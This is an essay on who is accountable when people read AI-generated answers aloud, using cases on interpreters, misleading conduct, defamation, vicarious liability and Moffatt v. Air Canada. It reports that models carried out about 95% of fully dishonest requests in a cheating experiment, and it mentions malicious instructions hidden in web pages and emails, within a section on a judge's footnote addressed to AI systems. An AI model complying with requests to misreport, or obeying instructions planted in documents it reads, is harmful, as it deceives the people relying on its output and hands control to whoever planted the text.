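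Owen can speak for himself even while he speaks for the company. Ludwig describes how spokespersons switch between speaking for their employer and speaking for themselves, sometimes to the employer's advantage. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, speaking for President Trump, told an interviewer that she was "just not buying" Obama's denial, then said she couldn't speak for the president on whether he believed it. Viewers could take her remark as the president's view, and he could later disown it. A salesperson who says "honestly, I'd leave it on all night" similarly adds his personal assurance to the company's claim, and a worried parent may rely on that assurance more than on the brochure.

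### Can the AI vouch for what it composed?

If the AI could make the claim itself, Owen might only be passing it on. Nickel (2013) partly supports this view in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. He argues that software can be the author of a message, such as driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no engineer composed and perhaps no human had ever considered. Yet he thinks it absurd to hold the software accountable for the directions it gives. In his view, either a person or company is responsible, or nobody is. He compares the software to an eight-year-old sent out for flour by her father, who is responsible for the purchase even though she chooses the bag.

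Nickel was writing about much simpler systems, as were Miller and Freiman (2018). In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, they proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for what machines tell us and listed four ways it differed from human testimony: machines were not playful, could speak only in the contexts they had been programmed for, made different kinds of error from people, and lacked moral worth. Chatbots are no longer limited to programmed contexts and, arguably, can be playful. Their greater fluency does not show that they have moral worth or could answer for a broken promise.

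Nickel proposed treating the machine as a proxy for whoever deploys it. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that an ordinary proxy has an obvious principal, while a chatbot often doesn't. This problem is milder in live relay, where a person speaks the machine's words instead of the machine speaking on a person's behalf. Anyone looking for a human to hold accountable for what Owen said can at least start with Owen.

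Someone has to accept responsibility for a statement if the customer is to have good reason to rely on it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) adds that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't supply grounds for it, or vice versa. Even if Owen had promised to pay for any damage, the heater would still have had no switch. The customer needed someone who knew about the heater and would answer for what he told her, and Owen sounded like that person.

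If Owen had repeated a colleague's mistake, he could have sent the customer to that colleague in engineering, who would then have had to explain herself. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, he can't pass his responsibility to the AI in this way, because it isn't accountable for what it produces. He can still cite its output as evidence, as he might cite a thermometer reading, and the evidence may be good if the tool is nearly always right. But Owen or his company has to vouch for that output, since the AI can't do so any more than a thermometer can.

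### The interpreter

Interpreters are the obvious comparison, because courts have also had to decide whose words they are speaking. In American criminal trials, a police officer may want to testify about what the defendant told her through an interpreter. The hearsay rule restricts evidence of what people said outside court, and the Constitution gives defendants a right to question the witnesses against them. The prosecution might therefore have to bring the interpreter to court if the English words count as the interpreter's statement, but not if they count as the defendant's own, since the right to question witnesses doesn't include a right to question oneself.

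In *United States v. Nazemian*, a 1991 case, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the words belong to the original speaker when the interpreter is merely a "language conduit". To decide whether that is so, a judge considers:

- which side supplied the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort
- how skilled and qualified the interpreter was
- whether what people did afterwards fitted the translation

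The Ninth Circuit still applied the test, which can be lenient, in 2024. In *United States v. Garcia* (1994), the court let a federal agent testify to what an interpreter had translated during a cocaine deal, even though the interpreter was one of the conspirators.

Magistrate Judge Ruth Miller applied the same approach in *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023), a case of alleged illegal entry in the District Court of the Virgin Islands. A border officer had interviewed the defendant at an airport through an interpreter from a commercial service. Miller reasoned that the interpreter had asserted nothing and had only repeated the defendant's words in English. Although the questions were simple, such as where he was born, she wanted to hear more about the interpreter's skill and possible motives before attributing the words to the defendant. She also noted that another appeals court had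 taken the opposite view in *United States v. Charles* (2013), holding that the defendant makes one statement in his own language and the interpreter makes another in English.

These rules govern what evidence a court may hear, not who must pay for a fire, but we can test their reasoning on Owen. His commission gives him a motive to distort what he relays, but he reads English well and repeated the text word for word. He would be an excellent conduit if fidelity were all that mattered.

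The rule doesn't help Owen because it assigns a sentence to its original speaker, and nobody said his sentence before he did. Nazemian had said something, so the court could attribute the English words to her. The reasoning in *Charles* doesn't help Owen either, since it would treat the statement as his own.

The comparison works better if a human wrote the false claim. If an engineer had listed the non-existent switch in a product sheet and the AI had copied that line onto Owen's screen, the engineer would have made the claim, and the software and Owen would have passed it on to the customer. Nickel classifies translation software as a medium, not an author, because it adds no observations or inferences to the text. Someone who reads out a machine translation of another person's words can therefore be a language conduit. Owen's tool, however, composed the answer and added a claim that no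 person had made.

### The mere conduit

Australian law forbids misleading conduct in trade, even by people who act honestly and carefully. But in *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), the High Court of Australia very much doubted that a company misleads anyone by relaying someone else's false information if it is plainly not the source and takes no position on whether the information is true, "merely passing it on for what it is worth". The company can say that it takes no position, or the circumstances can imply it.

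The High Court of Australia applied this reasoning in *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty Pty Limited* (2004). Jeffrey Butcher and Judith Radford agreed to pay $1.36 million for a waterfront house north of Sydney, planning to move its swimming pool. The estate agent's brochure reproduced a survey diagram from the seller's draft contract. The diagram put the high-water mark, and so apparently the edge of the property, beyond the pool, but the trial judge found that a correct survey would have put the line through the pool.

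Three of the five High Court judges held that the agent had not misled the buyers. The diagram was obviously a surveyor's work, and a small suburban agency doesn't present itself as an expert on boundaries. The buyers were shrewd and had a solicitor, an architectural designer and a builder to advise them. The agent had also stated in small print on the brochure that it believed its sources were reliable but couldn't guarantee their accuracy. Butcher never noticed the small print, but the judges thought a reasonable buyer making such a large purchase would have read the whole brochure.

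Almost none of this is true of Owen's call. The customer saw no small print and no diagram with someone else's name on it. She asked Owen a question and he said yes. Neither he nor the company can claim to have plainly passed on another's information, because the arrangement hid that there was another source. The law firm Lavan notes that an agent who endorses and adopts a claim is more than a conduit, and a confident "yes" sounds like an endorsement. The judges in *Butcher* also suggested that different tests might suit "plaintiffs of limited experience acting without professional advice in rushed circumstances", a description that fits a parent on the phone to a salesperson well.

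Owen and the company therefore can't rely on the AI's role as an excuse if nobody could see it, though Australian law doesn't make silence wrong in itself. Australian Contract Law's *Demagogue v Ramensky* quotes a judge who treated silence as "a circumstance like any other" and denied any general duty to disclose. According to Australian Contract Law's *Miller v BMW*, silence alone will rarely mislead unless the circumstances create a reasonable expectation that someone would reveal the fact. The customer might struggle to show that she expected to hear about the AI, but she doesn't need to, because her complaint is that Owen told her something false about the heater.

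Disclosure would help them, but perhaps not enough. If Owen had said "our AI says it switches off, but I haven't checked", the customer would have known to look further. But the agent in *Butcher* escaped liability partly because people don't expect an estate agent to survey land, whereas they do expect a heater company to know whether its heaters switch themselves off.

The law may also treat Owen and his employer differently. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Yorke v Lucas* (2014) explains that the court held that an individual involved in a company's misleading conduct was liable only if he knew the essential facts. Owen did not know that the switch was missing. But the statute in that case was aimed at companies, while its modern replacement applies to any person acting in trade or commerce.

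### Repeating a defamatory claim

Defamation law is much harsher on people who pass things on. Under the repetition rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is as answerable for it as if they had made it first. Adding "I've heard that" or "people are saying" doesn't help. In England, a speaker who defends such a remark as true must prove the underlying accusation, not just that they heard it from someone.

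The claim about the heater's switch damages nobody's reputation, so the rule doesn't cover it. But suppose Owen's screen had also warned about a rival: "Don't buy a Brunholt. Their heaters burned down two houses and they covered it up." If none of that is true and Owen reads it out, he can't defend himself by saying the AI wrote it. Strictly, he may not be repeating anything, since he could be the first person to say it. Brunholt might still lose in an English court, because a company has to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss, and one phone call rarely does that.

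This rule gives the answer the customer would want, but for a reason that has little to do with her. It protects Brunholt, which wasn't on the call and is harmed just as much whether Owen says "they covered it up" or "our AI says they covered it up". What the customer understood about the source makes little difference under the rule, though it matters a great deal in most conversations. If repeating words always meant making the claim, Kevin Lewis would have made Obama's denial his own, and nobody could report a rumour to question it. Even defamation law makes exceptions, such as for some neutral reporting of a dispute and for people who only distribute a publication without knowing what is in it.

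The rule shows that speakers can be responsible for a statement they didn't think of, but it can't explain why Owen's words to the customer count as his own while Lewis's words to the press do not.

### The argument from adoption

The difference is what the listener could reasonably believe. Someone who asks a person a question and gets a direct answer has a right to take it as that person's own unless something indicates otherwise. Owen knew the customer would do so. He could have corrected her with a few words, such as "the system tells me", and it was up to him to say them because he could see the screen and she couldn't. He adopted the sentence by leaving them out, and he owes her the same commitments as if he had composed it.

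Adopting a statement here means standing behind it, whoever wrote it. Owen's customer probably doesn't care whether he phrased the answer himself, as long as whoever said "yes" meant her to rely on it. Marta's interviewer cared both whether she stood behind her answer and whether it was her own. Marta adopted the promise to repay the staff but gave the false impression that she had thought of it. A relayer can therefore be fully committed to a statement and still deceive the listener about its source.

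Owen decided to answer from the screen, knowing he would have no time to check, so he can count as adopting what he repeated word for word, even if he made no decision about each sentence. Similarly, courts generally hold people to contracts they signed without reading, because the other side is entitled to rely on the signature.

Another objection is that if everyone comes to know that salespeople read from an AI, customers may no longer be entitled to take the words as the salesperson's own. This is plausible, and may already be happening in some call centres. Ludwig's account suggests that the commitment would then be the company's rather than disappear, because once customers understand that the salesperson is delivering the company's answers, he becomes more fully its spokesperson. A vague awareness that some people use AI would not be enough, because the audience has to know that this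 person is speaking for someone else. A job candidate usually isn't speaking for anyone else, so the words would still be hers.

Relaying also makes commitments harder to keep. If Owen learns next week that the heater has no switch, he ought to ring the customer and withdraw what he said. People have a fair chance of remembering an answer they composed, but someone who reads out a hundred generated answers a day may not recall which customers heard about the switch, and may unknowingly leave a dangerous claim uncorrected.

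### Coercion, ignorance and speech aids

Suppose the company docks Owen's pay whenever he departs from the text on the screen. The customer doesn't know this and has the same right to rely on his answer. Somebody is still committed to that answer, but there is now a stronger case that it is the company, which both supplied the words and required him to say them. On Ludwig's account, a spokesperson need only believe that he is saying what his principal wants said, and Owen does believe that. This seems to fit a worker under ordinary pressure who has no reason to doubt the text, but it is too generous if Owen knows that the switch doesn't exist. The customer asked him about her son's bedroom, and fear of losing some pay would not justify telling her that the heater was safe.

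A listener's entitlement to believe a statement commits the speaker to it only if the speaker had some real freedom to refuse to make it. A hostage with a gun to his head may tell a caller that everything is fine. The caller is entitled to believe him, but few people would say that the hostage had given his word or owed the caller anything for breaking it.

It also matters whether the speaker understands the words. Suppose the customer speaks Polish, and Owen, who doesn't, reads out a phonetically spelled reply from his screen saying that the heater is safe. Ludwig holds that what a spokesperson's utterance means depends partly on her intention to use the words with that meaning, and Owen has no such intention because he doesn't know what the words mean. It therefore seems wrong to say that he claimed the heater was safe. But he did lead the customer to think that he was talking to her, and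 he should answer for any harm that this pretence causes.

Most relayers who don't understand their words are not in this position. If Owen reads from his screen that "a thermal cut-out disconnects the element", he may not know what a thermal cut-out is, but he knows he is reassuring a parent. People often make claims they only half understand, as when a driver tells her husband that the car needs a new head gasket. Owen understands enough to adopt the reassurance, and he has reason to leave out what he doesn't understand.

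The argument applies differently to people who use AI because they have difficulty speaking. Suppose Lena, a colleague of Owen's, can't speak and types slowly. She enters "no, not overnight, blanket risk", and her device expands this and says aloud, "I wouldn't leave it on overnight, because a blanket could fall on it." The device supplies the voice and most of the wording, but the claim is Lena's. Owen's case had no original speaker, but here Lena is the speaker and the device is her interpreter. The *Nazemian* questions also make sense here: how accurate is the device, and has its maker built in any reason to distort what she means?

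Lena adopts the sentence because it expresses what she wanted to say, whether or not she tells the customer how she produced it. It would be mistaken and insulting to treat her words as less her own because software helped compose them.

The case is harder if the device adds something, such as "our engineers have confirmed this". Ludwig's rule for principals gives a sensible answer. Lena may disown a detail she never intended, but she endorses it if she notices it and doesn't correct it when she could. She needs longer than other people to correct something, so a listener who can hear that she is using a device should give her that time before holding her to every word.

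Lena's device might also listen to the customer and offer complete replies that she sends with one tap. If she reads a reply and agrees with it, the statement is hers. If it contains a claim that she has no time to check, she is in much the same position as Owen, although she has a better reason for using the tool. Without it she might not be able to take part in the conversation, whereas Owen could have said that he would find out and ring back.

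## Who is accountable: speaker, employer, vendor or developer

Owen adopted the claim that the heater switches itself off, so it counts as his. It doesn't follow that he should pay for the fire, lose his job or feel ashamed. People who ask who is accountable for relayed words may mean any of four things:

- Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly and deserves reproach for it.
- Legal liability is an obligation to compensate someone or accept a penalty, which a court can enforce.
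- Professional discipline is action by a licensing body, an exam board or a court against someone who broke the rules of a role.
- The duty to explain is an obligation to say what happened and why, and to hand over any records that would show it.

One kind of accountability can exist without the others. Owen's employer may owe the customer money even if nobody there did anything shameful. A regulator can strike off a professional whose dishonesty caused no financial loss. The judge in *Huffman* criticised Tom Applewhite in a published order for relaying AI output, but imposed no sanction. The vendor of Owen's tool may be the only party with the logs that show how the non-existent switch appeared on his screen, so it should have to explain this whether or not it was careless.

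### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral blame set two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The person must have controlled what she did, and she must have known what she was doing or been able to find out. A relayer rarely knows that a particular sentence is false, but she may be to blame for an earlier choice that left her unable to tell. Similarly, we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting off exhausted, even though he had no control at the moment of the crash.

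Han Won-seok, who came first in South Korea's tax accountant exam with a hidden camera and an AI, easily meets both conditions. Nobody made him cheat, and he knew the rules. He may not have known whether the AI's answers were correct, but that hardly matters, because he did wrong by passing them off as his own.

Applewhite had as much control as Han. Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026) reports that his pauses sometimes lasted 20 to 30 seconds. That is longer than most relayers get, and he could have asked for more time. What he knew is more debatable. He had prepared the system himself and may have thought it reliable. But checking is part of a lawyer's job, and once the judge had told him to argue the case himself, he could no longer assume she accepted what he was doing. He is to blame for reading out answers he hadn't assessed.

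A call-centre worker whose employer scores her on how closely she follows the screen is in a much weaker position. Her employer chose the tool and pays her less when she departs from it, and perhaps nobody has told her how often it is wrong. Her only earlier choice was to take the job. She still has some control over what she says and, like Owen, she can't use her pay as an excuse for repeating a claim she knows is dangerous. Otherwise she deserves little blame for relaying a false sentence, though she should still tell her supervisor what happened.

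### The speaker

One reason to hold the relayer responsible is that she is usually the last person who could have stopped the words from reaching the listener, and the only one the listener dealt with. Another is that if relayers could escape blame by saying the AI composed the answer, people would have a reason to use AI for answers they would be ashamed to compose themselves.

Experiments on delegation suggest that this worry is realistic. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten die rolls and paid them between one and six US cents for each number they reported. Higher numbers earned more. In the first study, with 597 people, 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. When a program reported for them, honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they specified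 which number to report for each roll, about half when they chose a dataset to train the program, and only about 15% when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did.

The researchers' explanation is that people cheat more readily when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act. A job candidate who tells her software to make her sound experienced has set such a goal, and the software may then invent the experience. The comparison is uncertain for two reasons. When people in a later study wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot, only about a quarter said they had asked for dishonesty. Also, in all these studies the program made the false report, while a relayer has to say it herself to another person, which may bring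 back some of her reluctance.

Some object to focusing on the speaker because she often understands the tool least and has the least money to pay for the harm. This objection is strong when somebody else chose the tool, but it does not help Han or Applewhite.

### The employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it selected and supervised them carefully. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, can insure against its risks and can change how staff do it. All three reasons apply to a company that puts AI answers on its salespeople's screens.

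In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information that its chatbot gave a customer, with no person relaying it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced rate within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund him. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had been negligent and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including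 interest and fees.

If an Air Canada employee had read the chatbot's answer to Moffatt over the phone, the airline would have had no better defence. It would still have supplied the false information, and it would also have been responsible for what the employee said. So a company doesn't reduce its liability to customers by having an employee relay the software's output, though it can then discipline the employee.

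The law firm Sidley gives American organisations a similar warning in *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026). It discusses a federal ruling in New York about officials who had ChatGPT sort grants by whether they involved diversity programmes, and says the decision has implications for any organisation that builds generative AI into its processes.

However, vicarious liability generally covers employees and not independent contractors, and companies often outsource their call centres. A company may still be bound by what a contractor's staff tell customers on its behalf, but that is harder for the customer to argue. Vicarious liability also seems unfair to an employer whose salesperson secretly uses her own chatbot against company rules, though the employer would probably still have to pay. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the House of Lords held a law firm liable for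 a clerk who defrauded a client, although the firm neither knew of the fraud nor gained from it. Holding the firm liable protects the client but doesn't mean the firm was to blame, and the salesperson's employer should be able to discipline her.

Marta, Han and a litigant with an earpiece are not speaking for an employer, so the only companies that could share responsibility with them are those that sold the tool or built the model.

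### The vendor that sells concealment

Vendors usually argue that their product only makes suggestions and that the user decides what to do with them. This is a fair argument from a company that sells an open tool to lawyers or call centres and is honest about its errors. It is much weaker from a company like Cluely, which can't claim that it failed to foresee deception because it advertised cheating and hid its window from the interviewer.

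Under American copyright law, a vendor's liability for what its users do can depend on how it promoted the product. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for people who copied films with its video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that companies could be liable for their users' infringement when they had promoted their file-sharing software for that purpose. A window hidden from screen sharing also has lawful uses, such as showing a presenter her notes, so the vendor's advertising is good evidence of what it is for. Legislators can also act against sellers directly. Since 2022 it has been a crime in England to sell essay-writing services to students in post-16 education, or to advertise them.

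DoNotPay, which planned to have a defendant repeat its software's words in traffic court, accepted more of the risk than most vendors do. It reportedly agreed to pay any fine, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2023). Its founder also offered a million dollars to anyone who would wear AirPods before the US Supreme Court and repeat exactly what the software generated. The law firm notes that paying a litigant to pursue a case as a publicity stunt may be unlawful in several states, under old doctrines against stirring up lawsuits. The state bar officials who warned the founder against his plans had leverage over him because practising law requires a licence, whereas helping a job applicant does not.

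The law mainly protects a vendor's customers, so a vendor of hidden tools is least likely to have to pay the people those tools deceive. The Federal Trade Commission penalised DoNotPay because subscribers might not have got the service they paid for. A Cluely user who gets the answers she paid for has no such complaint. The interviewer she misleads has a different complaint, but never dealt with Cluely and would have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty.

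### The developer of the model

The developer trained the model that produced the false sentence and probably knows more than anyone about how often the model makes things up. It can also change the model for every vendor at once, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to test for errors and publish what it finds. But people also use the model to study, translate and write, and the developer may not know that someone is reading a particular answer aloud to a customer.

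Courts have so far been receptive to developers that warn their users. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the warnings and the circumstances would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact. The journalist did not in fact believe it. In live relay, the listener hears the claim without the warning on the relayer's screen. Owen's customer, for example, had no reason to doubt him. A developer that warns only its users has therefore not warned the person most likely to be harmed.

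EU product liability law will become stricter for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A new directive treats software as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. The directive covers injuries and damage to homes, which would include the fire, but not purely financial losses such as the price of an unsuitable insurance policy. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a false answer is a defect in the software or merely information, which the directive doesn't count as a product.

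Ignorance is also a poor excuse for the developer when the vendor is open about its purpose. If a company advertises cheating, the developer can learn how its model is being used without reading any private conversations.

### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

When any of four parties could be accountable, the most visible one risks taking the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

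One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Misleading instruments made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she also points to the designers of the control room and to managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the car's safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

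The scored call-centre worker fits Elish's description best. Her employer controls the tool, the pace of the calls and her pay, but the customer hears only her. If the company would have penalised her for leaving out an answer, but reprimands her for giving it because it was false, it is using her as a crumple zone. The support staff whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied fit less well, because they could ignore suggestions and mostly did.

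DoNotPay's defendant would have been a partial fit. He would have chosen to take part, but he would have repeated legal arguments he couldn't judge, and the court could have punished only him for them on the spot. The company could have paid his fine, but he would still have been the one convicted if he lost.

Han, Applewhite and Declan's therapist were not "crumple zones", people blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Each chose the tool and could have done without it. Laimonas Jakstys, the witness in *Oneta*, wasn't one either, because he tried to shift blame from himself by saying ChatGPT was responsible for the voice from his phone.

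Elish's idea covers only people with limited control, so the criticism that anyone who works near a machine could use it as an excuse describes a misuse of it. Holding one person responsible also need not make another less responsible. An employer can be seriously at fault for rushing its staff, and a worker can still be at fault for a claim she knows is false.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had the opposite worry, that nobody would be responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can any longer predict or control what it will do. If blame requires knowledge and control, nobody can be blamed. In Owen's case, the developer didn't write the sentence about the switch, the vendor and the employer had never seen it, and Owen had no time to check it.

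Everyone except perhaps Owen could have predicted that the tool would sometimes invent a product feature, though nobody could have predicted that exact sentence. A company that gives such a tool to hurried staff is responsible for taking that risk, just as a restaurant with a dirty kitchen is responsible for an illness it couldn't have predicted exactly. In live relay, a person also decides to speak, which isn't true of most of the machines in this debate.

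This reply doesn't fully close the gap. Suppose the developer tested the model thoroughly, the vendor restricted it to approved documents, the employer gave staff time to check, and a false claim still got through. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame. But the customer's house has still burned down, and the law can require the company to compensate her without finding anyone at fault. Matthias's argument is therefore a much more serious problem for assigning blame than for requiring compensation.

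### How people assign blame in experiments

Elish studied public reactions to accidents. In everyday messaging, Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that blame moved the other way, from the human to the AI. Each participant (113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*) chatted with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and made sure that the conversation ended in agreement or disagreement. Some pairs used an ordinary messaging app, while others used Google Allo, which offered AI-written replies that a user could send with one tap. When the conversation failed, participants who had used Allo held their partner less responsible and assigned some of the responsibility to the AI. They did not assign the AI any responsibility for successful conversations.

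*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), which reports two later studies, offers a reason. People who saw that a message was AI-assisted treated it as weaker evidence of the sender's character, so they gave the sender less credit for a warm message and held a cold one against the sender less.

In both cases people knew about the AI. An interviewer who doesn't know will give Marta full credit for a good answer and full blame for a bad one. If he finds out later, he may decide that the bad answer wasn't really hers, but he will also know that she hid its source. These experiments also involved low stakes, and there is no reason to expect a customer whose house has burned down to be as forgiving.

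Researchers have studied cases with higher stakes by asking people to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice suits. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, using responses from 2023 and 2024. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

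Participants never rated the doctor noticeably lower for following the AI than for overruling it, and sometimes rated the doctor higher. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it, and the German groups showed the same pattern. When it recommended the unusual dose, ratings were similar whether the doctor accepted the advice (5.16 among Americans) or rejected it (5.03).

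Overruling an AI that turns out to be right is especially risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one of the two cases, a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong cut support for the patient from half to a third.

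The same research group then tested whether the order of work affected how people judged the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the results, which were published in March 2026. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a scan and that the radiologist had disagreed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants found that he had failed in his duty. When he had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 did, according to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified*.

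None of these doctors was relaying an AI's words in conversation, and in every story the patient came to harm, so the percentages don't carry over to call centres or courtrooms. But the findings suggest that speakers have an incentive to read out the AI's suggestion even where overruling it would serve the listener better, because they can expect no more blame for reading it out, and perhaps less. The radiologist reduced his blame by forming his own view before he saw the AI's, but a relayer with two seconds to reply doesn't have time to do that.

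### The judge's footnote to AI systems

Judge Rosenstengel tried to enlist AI systems in preventing live relay by addressing them directly in note 11, on the last page of her 34-page order. Radar Digital reports that she asked any system that notices a user seeking legal analysis during a hearing or trial to warn the user that courts generally frown on this. She also asked the system to advise the user to consult the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge in the case.

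Eugene Volokh, the law professor who published the judge's footnote on Reason, says it is unclear whether it will affect any AI program. A model could come across the footnote in its training data or in a web search, but most models won't have the text of the order available when they answer a legal question. An offline system like the one Applewhite described couldn't search for it. Developers also try to stop models from obeying commands found in documents, because criminals hide malicious instructions in web pages and emails, and a model that obeyed the footnote just because it appeared in a document would probably obey those instructions too.

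The developer could adopt the judge's request as its own rule, but the model would then have to detect that a hearing was going on. A tool that transcribes the room picks up plenty of evidence, such as someone saying "Your Honour" or a question addressed to counsel, but a chatbot that receives one typed question about disability law has almost none. The user could be a student, or a lawyer preparing the night before. The Korean AI companies made the same point about exam questions. To find out more, the developer would have to ask users where they are or monitor what goes on around them, which many people have good reasons not to want.

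Unlike a refusal, a warning does little harm when the model guesses wrong. A student can ignore it. A tenant representing herself would learn that she ought to ask the judge's permission, and she would still get her answer. The warning would help people who don't know the rules, but it wouldn't stop someone who knows them, because it would appear on the screen he is hiding. It might not have stopped Applewhite either, since he carried on after the judge had told him in person.

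Developers already have rules about how people may use their models. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbade academic dishonesty and deceit, as well as tailored legal or medical advice given without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The rule on advice would have counted against DoNotPay's courtroom plan but not clearly against Applewhite, who was a licensed professional. Anthropic's September 2025 policy addressed the problem more directly. For consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance, it required a qualified professional to review the content before it reached the public. A salesperson reading an insurance answer aloud can hardly meet that requirement, though it is unclear whether a tool on her employer's system would count as consumer-facing.

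Because these policies are contracts between developers and their customers, a deceived interviewer can't enforce them. A developer could also use them mainly to shift the blame onto users. They are more valuable if the developer enforces them, for instance by cutting off a vendor that advertises concealment.

How well an instruction prevents dishonesty also depends on its wording and placement. Köbis and colleagues gave instructions to cheat to four models from 2024 or earlier. The models carried out about 95% of the fully dishonest requests in a dice task and about 60% in a similar task about tax. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though they lost money by refusing. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice, added to the end of the user's request, worked best. Newer models may behave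 differently, but if the pattern holds, a vendor that knows its product is used during court hearings is far better placed than a judge or a developer to give the model an effective instruction.

A duty on the model is a duty on the companies that control it, because nobody can fine a model or strike it off a professional register. If the model fails to warn a user, someone at the developer or the vendor has to explain why.

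### A proposed division of responsibility

The division of accountability below is a proposal, not a description of current law. It depends on how much choice each party had, how much it knew or could have found out, and how much it stood to gain. Choice and knowledge should determine who deserves blame or discipline. Gain should count heavily in deciding who pays, because a party that profits from fast answers should also pay when those answers are wrong. The party that holds the records should have to explain what happened.

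| Party | Choice | Knowledge | Gain | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate who relays secretly | High | Knows the rules | A job or certificate | The deception, including loss of what she gained |
| Lawyer in a hearing | High | Trained to check | A fee | Unchecked answers, to the client, the court and the regulator |
| Scored call-centre worker | Low | Little about error rates | Wages | Reporting errors, and false answers she recognised |
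| Employer that supplies the tool | High | Can test it and read the logs | Sales and savings | Compensation to customers, and the pressure it puts on staff |
| Vendor that advertises concealment | High | Knows the purpose | Subscriptions | A share of the harm to listeners, and its design |
| Developer | Moderate | Knows general error rates, rarely the setting | A small fee per answer | Testing, publishing error rates and cutting off openly deceptive vendors |

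In Owen's case, the heater company should compensate the customer in full, so that she doesn't have to work out which of several businesses caused the error. The company could then recover some of the money from the vendor if the vendor overstated the tool's accuracy. Owen should explain what he read and when. He deserves some blame for giving a parent a confident answer about fire safety that he hadn't checked. He deserves less if his employer penalised him for hesitating, and much more if he had seen the tool invent features before.

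An employer should have to pay even for errors it took every reasonable step to prevent, because it can insure against them and the customer can't. A small firm with little bargaining power would have more reason to complain if the vendor's contract left it with the whole cost. That is a reason to limit such contract terms, but the customer should still be compensated.

The criteria are harder to apply to a tenant who secretly uses a chatbot while arguing against her own eviction. She chose to use it and has a lot to gain, but she may not know that the court forbids it, and she can't tell a sound argument from an invented one. She should have to correct any false statement once she learns it is false, but a judge has little reason to punish her the first time if nobody told her the rule.

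## What must be disclosed, by whom and to whom

Owen's customer might have checked the heater's manual if she had known that an AI was composing his answers. Most AI disclosure laws wouldn't have required anyone to tell her. Lawmakers wrote them with chatbots and automated callers in mind, so they usually require disclosure when a person interacts with an AI system. In live relay, only Owen interacts with the AI system, and he already knows what it is.

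### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out its main disclosure duties in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

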